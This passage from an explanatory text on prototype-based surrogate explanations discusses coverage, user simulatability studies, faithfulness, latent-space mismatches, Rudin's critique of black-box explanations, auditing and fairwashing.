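### Abstaining and deferring to f

A surrogate can be limited to a region of inputs, which Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) call its coverage in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. They trained linear models and decision trees to imitate neural networks within spheres of different sizes. In smaller spheres, the surrogates tended to match the network more closely or to be simpler. But a surrogate for a tiny region is of little use, so they treat coverage as a third goal alongside fidelity and simplicity.

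For a nearest-prototype surrogate, the natural rule is to answer only if the nearest prototype is within a set distance. Otherwise g can abstain or defer by returning f's label. The table shows the effect in the 0-to-10 example with prototypes at 2 and 5.

| Maximum distance | Inputs that g answers | Fidelity on those inputs | Agreement if g defers on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 65% | 65% |
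| 3 | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| 2 | 70% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 92% | 95% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 100% |

A limit of 2 removes all the errors between 7 and 10, where there is no prototype. It doesn't remove the errors between 3 and 3.5, which are close to both a prototype and the boundary. Lowering the limit to 1.5 excludes more inputs, all of which g got right, so fidelity falls slightly.

The last column can look too favourable, because when g defers, f supplies the label and no prototype explains it. With a maximum distance of 1, the combined system always agrees with f but explains only 40% of its answers. Unusual inputs are the most likely to go unexplained, so a builder should report coverage for rare groups as well as overall.

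For random forests, g can instead return a label only when the earlier bound from the trees' votes guarantees that it matches f's label. This guarantee holds even for inputs unlike the training data, but with deep trees g may label few inputs.

A distance limit is most useful when f is unavailable or takes a lot of computation to run. If f's label is available, a program can compare it with g's and withhold the prototype whenever the two differ. With tree distance, getting f's label takes almost no extra computation. The comparison catches every label disagreement, but not cases where f and g return the same label for different reasons.

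## What a person can learn from the surrogate

Fidelity measures how well a program that applies the nearest-prototype rule reproduces f's labels. A person reading the same prototypes has to judge the distances by eye, so g can match f on 95% of inputs while the reader predicts f much less well. The reader may also want to know why f gives a particular output, or want a simpler model to replace f. High fidelity alone does not show that g is fit for any of these purposes.

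### Predicting what the model will do

A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict its output. Tan and colleagues tested this in the 2020 version of their paper. They kept the answers of 42 participants, each of whom predicted a model's output for 13 vehicles. Participants were right 79% of the time with prototypes and 72% of the time with Shapley values, which score each feature's contribution to a prediction. Their confidence did not differ significantly between the two.

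The gap is about one vehicle in 13. The p-value of 0.035 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage for prototypes, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. A difference between two kinds of explanation also doesn't show that either is better than no explanation.

On an easy data set, people can often predict an accurate model's output by giving the true answer. If f is right on 95% of the vehicles, someone who knows all the right answers predicts f's output 95% of the time without looking at a prototype. The study provides some evidence that prototypes compare well with Shapley values on one task, but little evidence about the inputs that f gets wrong, which are often the ones people want explained.

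In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how well undergraduates predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. They included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so that giving the true answer would match the model only half the time. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and people as earning more or less than $50,000.

The prototype model in this study was a neural network that gives an input the label of the nearest prototype in latent space. Participants saw that prototype together with scores for up to six important features. They took one of two tests:

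- **Forward simulation.** Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants saw an input and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original output.

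Prototypes did not improve accuracy in forward simulation, where it changed by −2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9.6 points (p = 0.57). In counterfactual simulation, accuracy rose by 9.5 points, with a margin of error of 8.6 points (p = 0.03). The baseline for counterfactual simulation averaged 63% across all the methods.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. Participants in the forward test could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Someone using a nearest-prototype surrogate could consult the prototypes while predicting, so the test results may underestimate how useful the surrogate is.

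The positive result is also less secure than its p-value suggests. The study compared five explanation methods on two tests, which makes ten comparisons. If none of the methods had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value this low would occur about 28% of the time.

These participants were predicting the prototype network itself. With a surrogate, disagreements between g and f add a second source of error. If a person predicts g correctly 73% of the time, g has 90% fidelity, and the two errors are independent, the person predicts a two-class f correctly about 68% of the time.

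### Reading a list of prototypes

*Example or Prototype?* (Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the list as a global explanation. Participants saw four labelled signals, two for each class, and used them to label new signals. Some signals were heartbeats and others imitated the output of machine sensors. The analysis covered 2,190 answers from 73 students and researchers.

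One group saw real signals, which the researchers chose much as KMEx chooses its display images. The other two groups saw synthetic prototypes generated by two different neural networks.

| Prototypes | Heartbeats | Sensor signals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real signals | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Synthetic, from the researchers' own method | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Synthetic, from an earlier method | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

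The quality of a prototype seems to matter more than whether it is real, so these results do not clearly support the common preference for real examples. The best synthetic signals left out much of the noise in the real ones, which probably made the important shapes easier to see. The other synthetic signals did worse than the real ones.

Obermair and colleagues call their own method's lead clear because its confidence interval does not overlap with the others, but the intervals they print for all participants are too narrow. Intervals that narrow would require about 4,000 answers. The paper reports 2,190, which fits the intervals for the two subgroups of participants. The recalculated margins are about 3.3 points for real signals and 2.8 for the best synthetic ones, and the intervals overlap slightly. The difference would still be significant if every answer were independent, but they probably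 aren't, because each participant gave 30.

The study also had no group that saw randomly chosen signals, so it can't show how much careful selection helped. *Proto-lm* (2023) describes a text classifier that builds prototypes into a language model, and it includes such a control. Annotators predicted the classifier's outputs better with the prototypes relevant to each text than with random ones. When the annotators also saw the classifier's decision, their own accuracy fell slightly, which the paper attributes to their copying the classifier's mistakes.

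None of these later studies tested a nearest-prototype surrogate of a separate model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that controlled tests with people are hard to scale. Language models can stand in for the participants, but the same paper warns that they can bypass the explanations. If a simulated participant can predict f's output from the input alone, its success doesn't show whether the prototype would help a person.

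Asking people whether an explanation helps is easier than testing whether it improves their predictions of the classifier's output, but it is a poor substitute. Hase and Bansal had participants rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings made better predictions.

### Learning why the model does it

A surrogate can predict f's decisions well and still suggest the wrong reasons for them. Suppose f approves loans on income alone, and 95% of applicants either have a high income and own a home or have a low income and rent. A surrogate that compares applicants only by home ownership agrees with f on those 95%. A rejected tenant who reads it might conclude that buying a home would lead to approval, but f would still reject the application.

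*This Looks Like That* (2018), the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, points out that explanations based on prototypes added to an already trained model are not always faithful to the model's decisions, because the prototypes take no part in its computation.

Deriving the distance measure from f reduces this problem. For example, home ownership doesn't affect tree distance if no tree splits on it. But the surrogate then contains much of the original model, and the reader can't see that part. The reader sees two applicants and a label, but not why the two applicants count as close.

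The nearest-prototype rule is easy to follow once the distances are known, but the distances contain most of what f learned. For example, in a forest of 1,000 trees, an input might share 380 leaves with its nearest prototype and 360 with the second-nearest. If each path to a leaf has ten questions, fully explaining the 380 shared leaves requires listing 3,800 answers.

A reader who isn't told which features made a prototype the nearest may assume that an obvious resemblance did. Suppose f predicts reoffending from age and past offences only, and the nearest prototype to a 22-year-old black defendant is another young black man. Race had no effect on the distance, but the reader can see that both are black and isn't told that this was irrelevant.

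A program could explain why an input is close to its prototype by showing a range for each feature, such as an age between 34 and 43. The leaves that the input and prototype share define these ranges. Any record within all the ranges shares at least those leaves with the prototype, so it is always at least as close to the prototype as the input is. With hundreds of trees, though, the ranges may be barely wider than the gap between the input and the prototype, and they don't show which features mattered most.

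### Highlighting shared features

Karolczak and Stefanowski proposed a shorter answer in 2025 and developed it in *Alike Parts*. Their method highlights the "alike parts", which are the features that are important to f's predictions for both the input and its prototype.

In the basic version, the program uses the same squared and scaled importance scores as the feature-importance objective. It multiplies the input's score for each feature by the prototype's and highlights the features whose product is above average. A feature that matters for only one of the two records has a low product, so it isn't highlighted.

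The main example is a patient whom the diabetes data set labels as not having diabetes. A-PETE chose one prototype with its ordinary objective and another when the objective included the feature-importance term.

| | Patient | Prototype, ordinary objective | Prototype, with importance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Glucose | 102 | 62 | 125 |
| Blood pressure | 82 | 78 | 86 |
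| Skin thickness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body mass index | 30.8 | 32.6 | 37.6 |
| Family history score | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Age | 36 | 41 | 51 |
| Highlighted | | glucose | glucose, family history, age |

Karolczak and Stefanowski consider the last column more meaningful because family history and age are established risk factors for diabetes. That makes the explanation medically plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation describes the forest more accurately, since the forest may rely on features that a doctor would not.

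"Alike" is also easy to misread because the method compares a feature's importance in the two records, not its values. It highlights age for a prototype 15 years older than the patient but not for the one only five years older, so the highlighting does not mean that the patients are of similar age. Squaring the scores also removes their direction, so the method can highlight a feature that counts towards diabetes for one patient and against it for the other.

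The forest may also group the patient with the two prototypes partly because all three have zeros for the same two features. Nobody has a skin thickness of 0, so the zeros almost certainly stand for missing measurements. Karolczak and Stefanowski display the whole record, so a careful reader can notice the zeros, but the highlighting draws attention elsewhere.

The highlighted features reflect how important each feature is to f's two predictions. This is useful information about f, but it does not explain why this prototype is the nearest. For example, both predictions may depend heavily on age even though the two records fall on opposite sides of many age thresholds, which makes them farther apart.

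The worked calculation in both papers lists an importance of 3.65 for the ripeness of an apple, but a Shapley value for a forest's predicted probability cannot exceed 1. The numbers listed as importances may be the apples' feature values instead. Applying the printed formula to these numbers highlights only sweetness and ripeness, but the papers also highlight size.

The 2025 abstract claims that the method improves user comprehension. In 2026, Karolczak and Stefanowski described this as a hypothesis that rests on indirect measures and still needs tests with users. A useful test would compare how well users understand the same prototypes with the method's highlighting, with random features highlighted, and with no highlighting.

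### When similar vectors do not mean similar images

With neural networks, the reader may not be able to see the relevant features at all. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image patches that are close in latent space also look similar to people. They trained three versions of ProtoPNet, which compares image patches, on the CUB-200 bird photographs.

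One experiment started with a photograph of a correctly classified bird, whose head the network had matched to a prototype of a head. Tiny changes to the pixels, at most about 3% of the brightness range, were then chosen to move the match elsewhere. In the examples, the changed photograph looks the same to a person, but the network matches the head prototype to the bird's stomach with a very high similarity score. The predicted species stayed correct, so a test that compared only labels would not have detected the wrong match.

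Someone has to design such changes deliberately, but the other experiment used an ordinary kind of image damage. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a data set combined several sources. Compressed test images of those species closely matched sensible prototypes. The uncompressed originals had much lower similarity scores, although a person would see almost no difference between the two versions.

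The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression. A person who saw the matching patches would have thought the bird's shape or colour produced the match, because the display could not show the traces.

These examples prove that mismatches occur, but they don't show that mismatches are common in ordinary photographs. *This Looks Like That* reports that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are useful, but they are more worried about medical images, where a person is less likely than with birds to notice that a match makes no sense.

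KMEx also compares vectors from a trained encoder, so it could have the same problem, but the remedies are harder to apply. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training ProtoPNet on altered images made it more robust but less accurate. The encoder in a KMEx surrogate belongs to f, so retraining it would produce a different model from the one that needs explaining.

A similar difficulty arises with text. In one example from Hase and Bansal, the prototype network labelled a review of a "bittersweet film" as positive. The nearest prototype was a review praising a first-time director, and no word in the input review passed the threshold for importance. Participants had no way to tell why the network treated the two reviews as similar, or which changes would alter its output.

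### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

If a surrogate is readable and accurate, there may be no need to keep f. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models from the start when decisions seriously affect human lives. Her case against surrogates runs as follows:

1. An explanation, as the field usually uses the word, is a second model that reproduces most of the behaviour of a black box.
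2. If the second model were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
3. An explanation that people need alongside the black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
4. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, people can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black box either.

The second step concerns how the classifier computes its labels. A surrogate can match every label but compute them differently, as would happen in the loan example if every homeowner had a high income and every tenant a low one. A surrogate that matches every label can also be unreadable, because an exact copy may need millions of prototypes.

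An exact surrogate doesn't always make f unnecessary. Tree distance still requires f's trees, and KMEx still requires f's encoder, so nobody could delete f and keep g. But this is a weak defence of the surrogate, because g still depends on the part of f that people can't read. By Rudin's standard, such a g isn't an interpretable replacement for f.

Rudin's argument is strongest when the surrogate has a short list of prototypes and a distance that people can calculate from the features. If that surrogate matches f everywhere, keeping f only adds a risk of error. She points out that anyone who keeps both has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

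The fourth step holds only if we can't tell which explanations are wrong. A program that can run f can find every explanation whose label differs from f's and use f's label instead, although the remaining explanations may still give the wrong reasons. If f is unavailable, the objection stands. With a fidelity of 90%, a defendant can't tell whether their case is among the 10% where the surrogate disagrees with f.

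The last part of the fourth step does not follow. People can have reasons to trust f that don't depend on g, such as its accuracy on thousands of past cases with known outcomes. A bad surrogate removes one possible reason to trust f but doesn't change that accuracy.

Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A list of prototypes with its measured fidelity fits this description well, since it shows which labels f gives to typical inputs but not how f arrives at them.

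### Replacing the model

Anyone who plans to use g instead of f should judge g by its accuracy, not its fidelity to f. Comparing g with a nearest-prototype classifier whose prototypes were chosen using the true labels also makes sense, because copying f helps a replacement only if it improves accuracy.

Rudin argues that readable models often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. People most often use tree ensembles on this kind of data. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data.

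Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest about equally well.

Prototype layers for neural networks also tend to reduce accuracy only slightly. When Hase and Bansal replaced the final layer of their networks with prototypes, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.6% on film reviews and from 83.5% to 81.9% on income data. But these models still rely on the layers before the prototypes, so the results don't show that a fully readable model would be as accurate.

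### Auditing a model that belongs to someone else

Rudin's advice is for people who can choose the model. A defendant's lawyer cannot make a court abandon COMPAS, and a regulator investigating a bank has to examine the model the bank used. Rudin acknowledges that companies make money from keeping models secret and sees policy as the only way around this.

A surrogate can help an auditor decide what to test. If the nearest prototype to many rejected applicants is a young person with a short credit history, the auditor can query f with the same applications and a longer history. The evidence then comes from f, and g is only needed to choose useful queries. An auditor who can query f but not inspect it cannot use tree distance or latent distance.

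Someone who examines only the surrogate can draw false conclusions about the black box. Rudin describes how ProPublica, a news organization, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS does not. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Its scores may still differ between racial groups, but that is a separate finding, which an auditor can make without a surrogate.

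### Faithful surrogates that hide unfairness

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) found that surrogates with high fidelity can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an unfair model look fair.

Suppose a bank receives 500 applications from each of two groups, and f approves 300 from group A (60%) and 200 from group B (40%). The bank publishes a surrogate that rejects 50 of the approved applicants in group A and approves 50 of the rejected ones in group B. The surrogate therefore approves 250 people in each group and shows no gap in approval rates. It still agrees with f on 900 of the 1,000 applications, so the bank can truthfully report a fidelity of 90%.

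Within a group, the approval rates of f and g can differ by no more than the share of that group on which the two disagree. Write F_A and F_B for the fidelity in each group. Then

$$|\text{gap of } f - \text{gap of } g| \;\leq\; (1 - F_A) + (1 - F_B).$$

In the example, both fidelities are 90%, so the surrogate can hide a gap of up to 20 percentage points. The same overall fidelity can allow a larger hidden gap when one group is small. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and all the disagreements are in that group, a surrogate with 98% overall fidelity disagrees with f on a fifth of the group, so it can also hide a gap of 20 points.

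Many lists of prototypes have nearly the same fidelity, so the builder of a nearest-prototype surrogate can mislead readers by publishing the one with the smallest gap. The choice of people on the list can also mislead. Very different prototypes can produce the same boundary, so a bank whose model rejects mostly women might find a list on which the rejected prototypes are mostly men.

Reporting fidelity for each group exposes the altered labels but not the selective choice of prototypes. An auditor who can query f can more simply run it on the applications and compare its approval rates directly. If the bank allows access only to g, the auditor can neither run this check nor confirm the reported fidelity.
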